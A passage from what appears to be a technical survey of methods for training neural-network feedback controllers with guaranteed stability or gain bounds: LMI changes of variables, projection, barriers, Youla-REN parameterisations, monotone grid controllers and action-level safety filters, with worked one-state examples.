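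### Products of unknowns

In the one-state example, the storage function px² proves a gain of at most 0.5 for u = −kx if the matrix with rows (1 + 2p − 2pk, p) and (p, −0.25) is negative semidefinite. The product pk is what stops this from being an LMI in p and k. If we write q = pk and treat p and q as the unknowns, every entry is linear, and the condition becomes

q ≥ 2p² + p + ½.

This is the convex region on or above a parabola. Each point in it with p > 0 gives a certified controller k = q/p. The smallest such k is 3, at p = ½ and q = 1.5.

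With a single state, the acceptable pairs (p, k) also form a convex set, but this can fail with two states. One example is the plant x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, with stability as the only requirement. The controller u₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, u₂ = −x₂ is stable, because x₂ decays to zero by itself and x₁ then follows. Its mirror image, u₁ = −x₁, u₂ = 4x₁ − x₂, is stable for the same reason. The average of the two is u₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂, u₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, under which a state with x₁ = x₂ grows like eᵗ. The stabilising controllers therefore do not form a convex set. The set of controllers paired with their certificates is not convex either, because it would have to contain a certificate for this unstable average.

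If the controller measures the whole state, so that u = Kx, the standard substitution uses Q = P⁻¹ and KQ as the unknowns. The storage function x₁²/7 + x₂² certifies the first controller above, and x₁² + x₂²/7 certifies the second. Averaging their values of Q and of KQ, then solving for K, gives u₁ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂, u₂ = 0.5x₁ − x₂, which is stable. This average weights each controller by its certificate, which reduces the two dangerous coefficients from 4 to 0.5.

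### Controllers with memory

The substitution is harder to find when the controller measures only part of the state and has its own memory. In *Multiobjective Output-Feedback Control via LMI Optimization*, Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali (1997) recall that many had long believed a similar approach was unattainable for this case. They give a change of variables that works for linear controllers and many requirements, including gain bounds and passivity.

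The smallest case shows how it works. Let the plant be x' = x + u and the controller m' = am + bx, u = cm, with one memory state m. The certificate P is now a two-by-two matrix. Let p be its entry for the plant state and g its off-diagonal entry, and let r and h be the corresponding entries of P⁻¹. Since P times P⁻¹ is the identity, pr + gh = 1. The new unknowns are p, r and

n₁ = hc, n₂ = gb, n₃ = pr + phc + grb + gha.

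If we multiply the stability condition from both sides by a suitable invertible matrix, which does not affect whether it holds, all the products collect into these unknowns. Two conditions remain:

- the matrix with rows (2(r + n₁), 1 + n₃) and (1 + n₃, 2(p + n₂)) is negative definite;
- the matrix with rows (r, 1) and (1, p) is positive definite.

Both are linear. One solution is p = r = 2, n₁ = n₂ = −3 and n₃ = −1, which makes the first matrix diagonal with entries −2. To recover the controller, we choose g and h with gh = 1 − pr = −3, for instance g = −3 and h = 1. Then b = 1, c = −3 and a = −7/3, and the closed-loop eigenvalues have real part −2/3. Any other choice of g and h with the same product only rescales the memory.

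### From linear controllers to networks

A network adds two kinds of product. The first arises because the weight on each activation function's sector inequality multiplies the controller parameters that feed the function. Junnarkar and colleagues treat each such product as a new unknown, then divide by the weight to recover the parameter. The second kind is squares of controller parameters, which can appear, for example, when the performance output includes the control input. A Schur complement removes the squares by enlarging the matrix, just as the curved condition p ≥ q² became a two-by-two matrix with linear entries. This step needs sign conditions on the supply rate and on the description of the plant's uncertainty, which hold for gain bounds, passivity and the common types of uncertainty.

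Their Theorem 4 concerns controllers with as many memory states as the plant has states. For a fixed uncertainty description and supply rate, the new LMI has a solution if and only if some such controller passes the original check with P and the sector weights strictly positive definite. The change of variables therefore loses only borderline cases, though it keeps the original check's conservatism.

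The multiplier for the plant's uncertain block has to stay fixed during a projection. An activation function's weight can be absorbed into the controller parameters it multiplies because those are free, but the plant's multiplier multiplies fixed plant data and unknowns that already appear elsewhere. A poor choice of multiplier can rule out controllers that a better choice would certify. The earlier one-state plant with an extra block of gain at most 0.5 needed k ≥ 3.5, and the proof gave the block's inequality a weight of 1. With the weight fixed at 5, the best proof needs k ≥ 4.07. The weight could be left free in a problem this small, but not in the general change of variables. For the flexible rod, Junnarkar and colleagues fixed the weight at 5, and they point out that this number affects which controllers are feasible but not the bound on the modelling error.

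The restriction on memory comes from the recovery step, which inverts the matrix versions of g and h, so they must be square. For linear controllers and a single requirement, Scherer and colleagues show that extra memory would not help. Smaller controllers are harder to find because they add a non-convex condition on the rank of certain matrices. If the uncertainty description uses filters, their states count as plant states, so a more detailed description means a larger controller.

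A designer with several requirements, such as a gain bound on one signal and passivity on another, must prove all of them with the same P. In an example by Scherer and colleagues, the best possible value of one performance measure was 7.748 (lower is better), and the controller that achieved it also met a limit on a second measure. Their LMI design for both measures could guarantee only 8.956, although the resulting controller achieved 8.07.

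### One pass through the algorithm

Junnarkar and colleagues build the projection into a training loop, their Algorithm 1. Let θ stand for all the controller's parameters.

1. Lines 1 and 2 choose a starting controller, P and the sector weights. The controller may be random. In the experiments, it was a linear one that already passed the check, found by projecting the controller whose parameters are all zero.
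2. Line 4 performs an ordinary learning step, for example with PPO, which turns θ into θ′.
3. Line 5 searches for a P and sector weights that certify θ′. If the solver finds them, line 6 accepts θ′ unchanged, stores the new certificate, and the next learning step begins.
4. If the search fails, line 8 computes the new variables from θ′ and the most recent P and weights. The resulting point lies outside the convex set.
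5. Line 9 projects this point onto the set. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the new variables.
6. Line 10 extracts P and the sector weights from the projected point.
7. Line 11 holds this certificate fixed and finds the controller closest to θ′ that it certifies. With P and the weights fixed, the condition is convex in the original parameters.

The second projection is there because the first measures distance in the new variables. These mix the controller with its certificate, so two nearly identical controllers can be far apart in them. For the version with stability margins, Junnarkar and colleagues explain that converting the projected point straight back would give a controller that the certificate covers, but not necessarily the one closest to θ′. Line 5 of that version also searches over the multiplier of the uncertain block, so the multiplier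 can change between projections even though each projection holds it fixed.

### The same step with numbers

Suppose that the one-state controller is at k = 3 with p = ½, and a learning step proposes k = 2.5. No p certifies this controller, so line 8 computes q = 0.5 · 2.5 = 1.25. The point (0.5, 1.25) lies below the parabola, whose height at p = ½ is 1.5. Minimising the squared distance to the parabola leads to the equation

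8p³ + 6p² − p − 1.25 = 0,

with the solution p ≈ 0.42. The nearest point has q ≈ 1.28, so k = q/p ≈ 3.03.

The nearest certified controller to k = 2.5 is k = 3. The first projection misses it because the distance it minimises includes changes in p, and the shortest path to the parabola mostly changes p, from 0.5 to 0.42. That value of p can prove the gain bound only for k ≥ 2p + 1 + 1/(2p) ≈ 3.03. The second projection keeps p fixed, so it cannot correct the error. In general, the smallest k that a given p can certify exceeds the true limit of 3 by (1 − 2p)²/(2p).

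The overshoot from a single small step is tiny (a proposal of k = 2.9 ends at 3.001), but it can build up. If every learning step lowers k by 0.1, each projection pushes p further from ½, and after ten steps k has risen to 3.11. The eleventh proposal, 3.01, then passes the check in line 5, and the solver replaces p with some value between 0.45 and 0.55. At k = 3.11 the control cost is 2% above the constrained optimum, and smaller learning steps reduce the excess. The search for a new certificate therefore saves time and is also the algorithm's only means of undoing the drift.

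### Training in the transformed variables

The 2022 algorithm of Junnarkar and colleagues learns directly in the new variables. It starts from a random point in the convex set, then repeatedly takes a gradient step and projects the result back onto the set, so every controller used in training stabilises the design model. To run the controller, it converts the point into ordinary parameters, and it differentiates the reward through this conversion. If the plant contains a nonlinearity, the algorithm also solves a second convex problem after each projection, which holds the controller fixed and adjusts the nonlinearity's multiplier to leave more room for the next step. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* uses an older projection method and proves that if one step is feasible, later steps are too.

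In the one-state example, the 2022 scheme avoids the overshoot. The reward now depends on both variables through k = q/p, so the gradient step changes p as well as q. At p = ½ and q = 1.5, a plain gradient step on the control cost k²/(2(k − 1)) points in the direction (3, −1), which is perpendicular to the parabola at that point. The projection therefore returns to the same point, and k stays at 3 whatever the step size.

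Junnarkar and colleagues report, however, that in their experiments training on the original parameters varied less between random seeds and had fewer sudden drops in reward than training on the new variables. They attribute this to the final projection in the original parameters, which keeps the controller close to what the learning step proposed. The conversion is strongly nonlinear in larger problems, and a small change in the new variables can change the controller a great deal.

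### Skipping projections

Enforcing the requirement only on some updates saves time, but the controllers in between are not guaranteed to meet it. In the example, five unprojected steps of 0.1 take k from 3 to 2.5, where the gain is 0.67. A projection then returns k to about 3.03 in one jump. The intermediate runs violate the requirement and produce records for controllers that nobody is allowed to use, and the jump undoes what the program learned from those records. In the pendulum experiments, the reward was lower when the requirement was enforced only once in 20 updates.

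### Cost and numerical trouble

The projections require the most computation. If the plant has n states and the network has N activation functions, and both numbers are large compared with the number of inputs and outputs, Junnarkar and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic grows as (n + N)⁶ for either projection and as (n² + N)²(n + N)² for the certificate search. The estimates differ because the unknowns in a projection include the whole controller, which has on the order of (n + N)² parameters, whereas the search solves only for P and one weight per activation function.

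The pendulum controller has 361 parameters, with n = 2 and N = 16. According to these formulas, doubling N to 32 would multiply the work of a projection by about 45 and the work of a search by about 12. A plant with ten states and a network with 200 activation functions, which is still small by the standards of deep learning, would multiply the work of a projection by about 2.5 million. The algorithm runs the projections only when the search fails, which reduces the average work but doesn't change how quickly the work grows with n and N.

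Converting a projected point back into a controller can also cause numerical problems. In the example with one memory state, recovering the controller means dividing by g and h, whose product is 1 − pr. This was harmless with p = r = 2. With p = r = 1.01, n₁ = n₂ = −2 and n₃ = −1, the conditions still hold, but gh is only −0.02 and the recovered coefficient a is about −100. The controller's memory then reacts within a hundredth of a second, which is the time step of the pendulum simulation. A projection tends to produce such cases because it stops at the edge of the set, and pr = 1 on part of that edge.

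Scherer and colleagues recommended accepting a slightly worse optimum and using the slack to push the matrix away from this edge. Line 9 does this by first finding the smallest possible distance. It then allows a distance up to β times as large (β = 1.05 for the flexible rod) and, within this limit, makes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (r, 1) and (1, p) as large as possible. The relaxed point usually lies inside the set, in which case the second projection helps even with a single parameter. With β = 1.1, the relaxed point in the example could be p = 0.42 and q = 1.29, which gives k = 3.07, and line 11 would bring k back to 3.03. As a further precaution, Junnarkar and colleagues replaced the off-diagonal 1 with a larger number. The 1.5 they used for the pendulum would require pr > 2.25 in the example with one memory state, which rules out some valid certificates.

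If a network's activation functions feed back into one another, its equations must also have exactly one solution. The dissipativity condition almost guarantees this, but its inequality is not strict. For a single unit w = φ(aw + y), it allows a = 1, and a ReLU unit with a = 1 has no solution when y is positive. Adding the strict inequality to both projections solves the problem, and this inequality is still linear in the new variables. Ordinary layered networks don't need it, because their projection only has to keep certain entries at zero, which is also a linear condition.

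### Penalising positive eigenvalues

The penalty that Junnarkar and colleagues tried on the pendulum and the flexible rod avoids semidefinite programs during training altogether. It adds to the PPO loss the term

λₛ · max(0, largest eigenvalue of E),

where E is the matrix that must be negative semidefinite. The certificate becomes part of what the program trains. To keep P positive semidefinite, they write it as P̃ᵀP̃ and let gradient descent adjust P̃ freely, along with the multipliers. Each update then costs an eigenvalue calculation, and no change of variables is necessary because gradient descent can handle products of unknowns.

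In the one-state example, training with the two-by-two matrix settles at k = 3 only if the weight λₛ is at least 1.875. With a weight of 1, it settles at k ≈ 2.62 and p ≈ 0.56, with a gain of 0.62. If we write the same requirement as the three-by-three matrix that results from the Schur complement, the threshold rises to 2.25. Rewriting or rescaling the inequality can change the size of its eigenvalues without changing the requirement, so a weight that works for one problem is a poor guide to the weight needed for another. This fits the penalty's uneven results on the two tasks.

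### Training with a barrier

A barrier acts before the controller reaches the edge of the certified set. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, write the requirement as a matrix M that must be positive definite, and minimise

loss − ρ log det M.

As the smallest eigenvalue of M approaches zero, the second term grows without limit and pushes the parameters back. The number ρ sets how early this term acts. For the one-state example, with p free to adjust, training settles at k ≈ 3.26 for ρ = 0.1 and at k ≈ 3.03 for ρ = 0.01. Lowering ρ during training therefore moves the controller toward the constrained optimum from the safe side.

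The barrier works only inside the certified set, so training must start with a certified network. A long enough step can still jump across the edge of the set, and the determinant would not reveal every jump, because two negative eigenvalues make it positive. Pauli and colleagues therefore attempt a Cholesky factorisation, M = LLᵀ with L lower triangular and invertible, after each step. They also use this factorisation to compute the gradient. It exists exactly when M is positive definite, so a network that passes this test is certified, whereas a penalty does not guarantee certification during training. In practice they choose small steps and shrink them as training goes on. Like the penalty, the barrier works when unknowns are multiplied together.

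They tested it on image and point classifiers rather than controllers. The requirement was a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in its input. The table shows results over 20 random starts on their smallest problem, a network with two layers of ten tanh units and a Lipschitz limit of 50. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, is an older scheme that also solves semidefinite programs during training. In the "linear" barrier the sector weights are fixed in advance, and in the "bilinear" one they are trained too.

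| Method | Highest Lipschitz bound | Mean test accuracy | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 28,197 | 0.868 | 1 |
| Projection after each step | 49.5 | 0.902 | 7.35 |
| ADMM | 49.1 | 0.851 | 78.7 |
| Barrier, linear | 48.1 | 0.904 | 1.30 |
| Barrier, bilinear | 44.7 | 0.903 | 1.15 |

Networks trained with the barrier were as accurate as those trained with projection and took about a sixth of the time to train. The difference in training time was greater for larger networks. On handwritten digits, a network with layers of 100 and 30 units took 1.74 times as long to train with the barrier as without a constraint.

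The same reduction in computation may not be possible for controllers. Pauli and colleagues speed up the factorisation by using the fact that the Lipschitz matrix of a layered network has nonzero blocks only on and next to its diagonal. The dissipativity matrix of a controller with memory and fully connected activation functions lacks this pattern. Still, the work of factorising a full matrix grows as the cube of its size, compared with the sixth power for a projection. The need for small steps may be a bigger problem. Policy gradient estimates are noisy, so an update can land well outside the certified set. A projection can repair such an update, but a barrier method has to reject it and try a shorter one.

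## Can the guarantee be built into the controller so that any parameters are safe?

Projections and barriers stop training from leaving the safe region. An alternative is to choose parameters so that every value is safe. In the one-state example, we can write k = 3 + s² and train s instead of k. Every real s then gives an L2 gain of at most 0.5, so we can use ordinary gradient methods without checking each update.

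No formula this simple describes all the networks that satisfy a dissipativity condition. For stability, however, there is a classical construction. With an extra limit, it also guarantees an L2 gain, but it then covers only some of the controllers that achieve that gain.

### Reacting only to prediction errors

In the 1970s Dante Youla and colleagues, and independently Vladimír Kučera, showed how to derive all the linear controllers that stabilise a linear plant from just one of them. The result is called the Youla parameterisation.

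Suppose the one-state plant already has the stabilising base controller u = −4x, and we add a correction v, so that

u = −4x + v and x' = −3x + v + d.

The controller also runs a predictor, which is a copy of this loop without the disturbance:

x̂' = −3x̂ + v.

Subtracting the two equations gives the prediction error x̃ = x − x̂:

x̃' = −3x̃ + d.

The correction cancels because it moves the plant and the predictor by the same amount. Now let v = Q(x̃), where Q is any stable system, linear or not. The disturbance d determines x̃, Q turns x̃ into v, and v and d together drive x. Because each system in this chain is stable and nothing feeds back to the start, the whole chain is stable.

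Feeding x itself to Q would create a second feedback loop. With Q(x) = 3x, the controller becomes u = −x, and x no longer returns to zero after a disturbance. With Q(x̃) = 1000x̃, the loop remains stable, although its L2 gain is about 111.

Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, apply the same idea in discrete time to plants whose state the controller cannot fully measure. An observer estimates the state x̂, predicts the measurement Cx̂ and corrects the estimate by L times the prediction error. If the model is exact, the matrix A − LC and the disturbances alone determine the estimation error, whatever the control input does. The closed-loop response is

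z = T₀d + T₁Q(T₂d),

where z contains the states and inputs. T₀ is the response of the base loop to disturbances, T₂ turns disturbances into prediction errors, and T₁ is the effect of the correction on z. All three are stable linear systems.

The construction also leaves out no stabilising controller. In the one-state example, u = −kx corresponds to a Q with one memory state m:

m' = −(k − 1)m + (4 − k)x̃, v = (4 − k)(m + x̃).

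This Q is stable exactly when k > 1, which is also when u = −kx stabilises the plant. Wang and colleagues prove the same correspondence for nonlinear controllers, using a stricter notion of stability. A system is contracting if two runs with the same input but different starting states converge exponentially, and Lipschitz if its incremental gain is finite. A controller makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz if and only if it has a contracting and Lipschitz Q.

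### A network that is stable for any weights

Training still needs a rich set of stable systems Q whose parameters are unconstrained. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) provides one. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has the same form as the controllers of Junnarkar and colleagues, but works in discrete time.

A REN is contracting if a certain matrix H, built from its weights, a storage function and the sector weights, is positive definite. The usual approach is to search for weights that satisfy this condition. Revay and colleagues instead take an arbitrary matrix X, set

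H = XᵀX + εI

with a small positive ε, and read the weights off the blocks of H. This H is positive definite for every X, so every X gives a contracting network.

The smallest case is a linear system q(t + 1) = a·q(t) with one state, which is stable if |a| < 1. The construction reduces to

a = 2h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂),

where h₁₁, h₁₂ and h₂₂ are the entries of H. Positive definiteness makes |h₁₂| less than √(h₁₁h₂₂), which is never more than the average of h₁₁ and h₂₂, so |a| is always below 1. For example, the X with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) gives a ≈ 0.43 if we ignore ε.

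The same trick does not work directly on the dissipativity condition for a whole closed loop, because some entries of the matrix in that condition contain the plant's fixed equations. An arbitrary positive definite matrix would usually correspond to a different plant. Q is outside any feedback loop, so all its equations can be chosen freely.

A modified construction gives every network a Lipschitz bound the designer chooses in advance. If the network has no offsets, so that zero input produces zero output, the same bound applies to its L2 gain. Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough REN can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz Q as closely as desired for inputs of bounded size. But if a REN's activation functions feed into one another, solving for their outputs can be slow in large models.

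L2RU, a newer architecture by Leonardo Massai and Giancarlo Ferrari-Trecate, also has a prescribed L2 gain for all parameter values. It alternates linear systems of bounded gain with static nonlinear functions. The gain of such a chain is at most the product of the gains of its parts, but the true gain can be well below this product because one part may suppress the signal that the previous part amplifies most.

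### From stability to a gain below 0.5

The example with Q(x̃) = 1000x̃ shows that built-in stability does not limit the effect of disturbances. To keep the gain of the one-state loop at or below 0.5, we can limit the gain of Q. Three gains matter: from d to x without a correction, from d to x̃, and from v to x. Each is 1/3. If Q has gain q, the triangle inequality gives

‖x‖ ≤ ⅓‖d‖ + ⅓ · q · ⅓‖d‖ = (1/3 + q/9)‖d‖,

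which is at most 0.5‖d‖ if q ≤ 1.5. A REN or L2RU network with this limit therefore meets the requirement for any parameters. If Q has no memory and |v| ≤ 1.5|x̃| at every moment, its parameters may even change while the plant is running.

No larger limit on the gain alone would work, because Q(x̃) = 1.5x̃ brings the loop to exactly 0.5. The bound is conservative because it treats a correction that strengthens the base controller like one that weakens it. The formula for the Q of u = −kx gives a gain of 1.5 at k = 3, so the limit admits the weakest acceptable controller. For k above 4, the gain is k − 4, so the limit excludes every k above 5.5, although those controllers suppress disturbances better. It would exclude u = −8.14x, the best linear controller from x(0) = 10 in the quartic example.

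A certificate that distinguishes the two directions is less restrictive. Let Q consist of a fixed part and a trained part,

v = −2x̃ + R(x̃),

and give R a gain of at most 3.5. Then the integral of (v + 5.5x̃)(1.5x̃ − v), which equals 3.5²x̃² minus the square of R's output, is never negative up to any time. With the storage function S = ½x² − ½xx̃ + ⅝x̃²,

S' + (1/7)(v + 5.5x̃)(1.5x̃ − v) − (0.25d² − x²)
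= −(1/7)(v − 3.5x + 3.75x̃)² − ¼(d − x − 1.5x̃)².

The right side is never positive, so the L2 gain is at most 0.5. This condition allows every k from 3 to 9.5, and any optimiser can still train R without constraints.

A stronger base controller also allows Q a larger gain. For the base u = −kx, the triangle inequality allows a gain of up to (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is zero at k = 3 and 7.5 at k = 6. But the base must meet the requirement with a margin, and a very strong base may use a lot of control effort or amplify sensor noise.

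For a linear plant with an exact model, the exact gain requirement is convex in Q. If Q₁ and Q₂ both meet it, averaging them averages their responses, so by the triangle inequality the gain stays within the limit. In the earlier example, by contrast, the average of two stabilising controllers was unstable. Because of this convexity, when Q is a weighted sum of fixed linear systems, a solver can find the best weights under the exact gain limit for any convex cost. Convexity helps little with a REN, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their outputs.

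Wang and Manchester (2021) prove the stability theorem in *Youla-REN* with the same argument as the certificate above, adding a quadratic inequality for the base loop to one for Q. The sum leaves a supply rate in the disturbance and the performance output, so the method could in principle certify a chosen performance level, but they use it to prove stability and a finite gain.

### Experiments with Youla-REN

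Most of the experiments use a linear model of a pole balanced on a moving cart. Wang and colleagues trained controllers with 10 memory states and 20 activation functions for two costs, one quadratic and one that heavily penalises inputs above 2. Over ten random seeds, Youla-REN reached the lowest final cost in the fewest passes. The projection method of Gu and colleagues appeared to get stuck in local minima after its first projection.

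The table gives the computing time per training pass, in seconds.

| Activation functions | 20 | 50 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.64 | 2.98 | 8.43 | 18.77 | 36.76 |
| Youla-REN | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Youla-REN was about 20 times as fast with the smallest network and 200 times as fast with the largest. Part of the difference may come from the software, since the projection used Python routines and everything else ran in Julia. It is harder for software to explain why the speed gap grew with network size, but that growth fits the heavy computation that semidefinite programs require.

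Wang and Manchester let the pole's mass vary between 0.2 and 2. Their networks had about 255,000 parameters, compared with 361 in the pendulum controller of Junnarkar and colleagues. Youla-REN came within 0.55% of the cost of an optimal controller that knows the mass. In the same arrangement, a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a common type of recurrent network) without a gain limit had a cost 7.7% above the optimum, and 16% above it when the cart started in positions outside the training range.

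With a penalty on inputs above 5, a nonlinear Q outperformed a linear Q by 11.5%. With the cost u², training found a stabilising controller that used little effort, instead of one that did nothing. The state sometimes settled away from the target because neither the cost nor the stability guarantee ruled that out.

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent experiments. One uses a two-state plant whose optimal controller has almost no stability margin. It compares Youla-REN controllers with "residual" controllers, in which a REN receives the measurement itself instead of the prediction error. Some residual controllers looked stable during the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN controllers stayed stable in the longer tests and came close to the optimal cost. A controller this close to the optimum probably has little stability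 margin either, and a guarantee for an exact model doesn't prevent that.

Another experiment uses the cart again, with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. Barbara and colleagues limited the gain of Q so that the loop would stay stable for every mass in that range, and used a filter to allow larger gains at frequencies where the loop would remain stable with them. The trained controller's cost was close to that of a time-invariant linear-quadratic controller designed for the true mass. Residual LSTM controllers became unstable for light poles in long tests.

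They then removed one component at a time. A linear Q settled at a much higher cost, and removing the filter also raised the cost. Feeding the network the measurement instead of the prediction error hurt performance the most, because the stability condition then required a much smaller gain.

These experiments mostly computed gradients by differentiating through a simulator, which requires the plant's equations. Wang and colleagues also trained with random search, which perturbs the parameters and compares costs. Every perturbed controller was stable on the model, whereas a projection method would have had to project each one before testing it.

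### When the model is wrong

The cancellation depends on the predictor being an exact copy of the loop. Suppose the true plant is x' = 1.5x + u + d, while the predictor still uses the coefficient 1. The prediction error then follows

x̃' = −3x̃ + 0.5x + d.

The correction affects x, and x now affects x̃, so Q is part of a feedback loop again. By the small-gain theorem, a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. The gain from v to x̃ is 1/15, so a stable Q may have any gain below 15. Using the triangle inequality to keep the loop's L2 gain at 0.5 limits Q's gain to 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the exact model.

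Reacting to prediction errors still helps. If Q received x directly, the relevant gain would be 0.4 and the stability limit would be 2.5 instead of 15. Wang and Manchester found a similar ratio in the first cart experiment with uncertain mass, where Q could have a gain of 60 when it received prediction errors but only about 6 when it received the state.

Nonlinear plants can break the cancellation even if the model is exact. Barbara and colleagues give the example x(t + 1) = ½|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), without its reference signal here, and a predictor with the same equation but no disturbance w. The next prediction error is

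½|x| − ½|x̂| + w,

which depends on the signs of x and x̂, and therefore on the input. With a certain steep Q and a constant disturbance of 2, two runs from different starting states never converge. The error stays bounded, however, because ½|x| − ½|x̂| is at most half as large as x − x̂. A disturbance of at most 2 therefore cannot hold the error above 4.

They prove that this holds in general for nonlinear plants with partial measurements. The closed loop responds smoothly to known inputs, such as reference signals, and its response to unknown disturbances stays within a bound proportional to their size. The proof assumes that the base controller already makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz, and that the designer has a contracting observer that reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. Finding such an observer for a complicated robot may be harder than training the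 network.

### Performance boosting

If the controller measures the whole state, it can start each prediction from the last measured state instead of the last predicted one. In the example, x(t) − ½|x(t − 1)| − u(t − 1) is exactly the disturbance, whatever the input was. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, build their method on this. For a plant x(t) = f(past states and inputs) + w(t), the controller computes

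ŵ(t) = x(t) − f(past states and inputs), u = M(ŵ),

where M is a stable network such as a REN. They call it performance boosting because the plant must already be stable, or a base controller must have stabilised it. The network then improves performance over a finite run while the loop remains stable for all time.

For a stable plant with an exact model, the method can produce every controller that keeps the plant stable, and no others. If the plant needs a base controller that is not itself a stable system, the method still guarantees stability but may miss some stabilising controllers.

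When the model is inexact, Furieri and colleagues require

gain of M < 1 / (γ_Δ(γ_F + 1)),

where γ_Δ is the gain of the modelling error and γ_F is the gain of the true plant from inputs and disturbances to states. With γ_F = 2 and γ_Δ = 0.1, M may have a gain of up to 3.3. As the modelling error shrinks to zero, the limit disappears.

The same proof bounds the gain from disturbances to states. For an exact model, the bound is γ_F(1 + γ_M), where γ_M is the gain of M. This is never lower than γ_F, so the bound limits how much the network can worsen the gain but cannot certify an improvement over the existing loop. A designer who requires a lower gain needs a better base controller or a certificate that uses more than gains.

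Limits on states and inputs can also hold for any parameters if the disturbance has a known maximum. In the one-state example with base gain 4, suppose |d| never exceeds 0.6, and a final tanh layer keeps |v| below 0.9. The loop follows x' = −3x + v + d, so if it starts at rest, |x| stays below 0.5 and |u| is at most 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9. Such limits are conservative because they are calculated as if v and d always pushed in the same direction.

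### Monotone controllers for power networks

Sometimes the shape of the control law is enough to provide the guarantee without a predictor. Wenqi Cui, Yan Jiang and Baosen Zhang used this approach for frequency control in power grids. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid frequency falls. Batteries and other devices with power electronics can respond to the frequency at their own location, and a neural network can learn how strongly they should respond.

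In a standard model, generator i has inertia Mᵢ, phase angle θᵢ and frequency deviation ωᵢ = θᵢ', with

Mᵢωᵢ' = pᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Here pᵢ is the net power supplied at that location, uᵢ is the power that the controller and natural damping remove, and the sum is the power flowing out through the lines. Let ω* be the common frequency deviation at equilibrium. Take as storage function the kinetic energy ½ΣMᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² plus the energy stored in the lines relative to the equilibrium. The line terms cancel, just as in the connection of two passive systems, which leaves

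S' = −Σᵢ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*)).

If every uᵢ is an increasing function, no term in the sum is negative, so the stored energy never grows. A network can be built to be increasing whatever its parameters, for example by making it piecewise linear with each slope equal to the square of a parameter plus a small constant. The proof works for any inertias and line strengths, so the controllers can be designed without knowing them. It assumes lines without losses, and it covers only states near an equilibrium at which the angles at the two ends of each line differ by less than 90 degrees.

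Monotonicity alone does not guarantee a performance level, but a minimum slope can. In the one-state example, the law u = −3x − g(x) gives a gain of at most 0.5 for every nondecreasing g with g(0) = 0. The best memoryless law for the quartic cost has this form, so using a monotone network for g sacrifices no performance here beyond the network's approximation error. The argument works because the controller measures the only state and acts on it directly. The pendulum controller measures only the angle, and no similarly simple constraint on its shape is available.

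### Built-in guarantees or projection?

Building the guarantee into the controller removes semidefinite programs from the training loop, which makes much larger networks practical. It also prevents a projection from undoing the gains of a learning step.

Projection is better suited to a specific performance requirement. The method of Junnarkar and colleagues needs neither a base controller that meets the requirement with a margin nor a separate limit on Q. In the one-state example it allows every k ≥ 3, whereas the simplest built-in limit stops at 5.5. The method's sector inequalities are conservative in other ways.

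The Youla form covers all stabilising controllers only if Q can be as large as necessary. The finished controller also contains the predictor or observer, which adds at least as many memory states as the model, so a small network trained by projection may be easier to run on cheap hardware.

Projection and built-in guarantees both need a model and a bound on its error. Projection includes the uncertain block in the certificate, while a built-in guarantee requires the designer to calculate the gain from the correction to the prediction error. Barbara and colleagues call this gain a critical quantity and say that tight bounds on it are still needed for complex systems such as robots. The published timing comparison used a projection method that guarantees only stability and solves a semidefinite program at every gradient step. The method of Junnarkar and colleagues skips the projection when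 a controller passes the check, so it may be closer in speed to the built-in approach. A fair comparison would train both for the same gain limit on the same plant.

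## Can unsafe actions be corrected one at a time?

The methods so far make a controller safe through its parameters, either by projecting them onto a safe set or by choosing a parameterisation in which every value is safe. A safety filter does not change the network, but checks each action before the plant receives it. If the action is unsafe in the current state, the filter replaces it, usually with the nearest safe action.

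### The nearest allowed action

Let û be the action that the network proposes in state x, and let C(x) be the set of actions allowed there. The filter applies

u = the member of C(x) that minimises |u − û|².

For a limit on the L2 gain, C(x) contains the actions that satisfy the dissipation inequality whatever the disturbance is at that moment. In the one-state example, with S = x²/2 and a limit of 0.5, the condition is

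x(x + u + d) ≤ 0.25d² − x² for every d.

The worst disturbance is d = 2x, and substituting it gives

xu ≤ −3x².

At x = 1, a proposed −2 therefore becomes −3, while a proposed −5 passes unchanged. Whenever the condition has the form ηᵀu ≤ ζ (here η = x and ζ = −3x²) and η is not zero, the nearest allowed action is

u = û − max(0, (ηᵀû − ζ)/ηᵀη) · η.

The proof of the gain bound requires only that every applied action satisfies the inequality. The bound therefore holds however the network computes its proposals, even if the weights change while the plant is running. It also holds with exploration noise, as long as the training program adds the noise before the filter.

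A filter that corrects actions one at a time can allow nonlinear control laws. For the cost x⁴ + u², filtering the unconstrained optimum produces exactly the nonlinear law described earlier, which is the best memoryless law within the gain limit.

However, the filter's storage function stays fixed, and a poor choice lowers reward. With S = x², the condition becomes xu ≤ −3.5x², which excludes some acceptable controllers. Even S = x²/2 excludes the earlier controller that switches from −2x to −3x only after a disturbance, because the filter would apply −3x from the start.

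If the performance output includes the control input, the filter also has to limit large inputs. For example, with |e|² = x² + u², a gain limit of 2 and S = 4x², the allowed actions at x = 1 run from −5.73 to −2.27, so the filter would weaken a proposed action of −10.

### Training through the projection

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, make the filter the last layer of the network.

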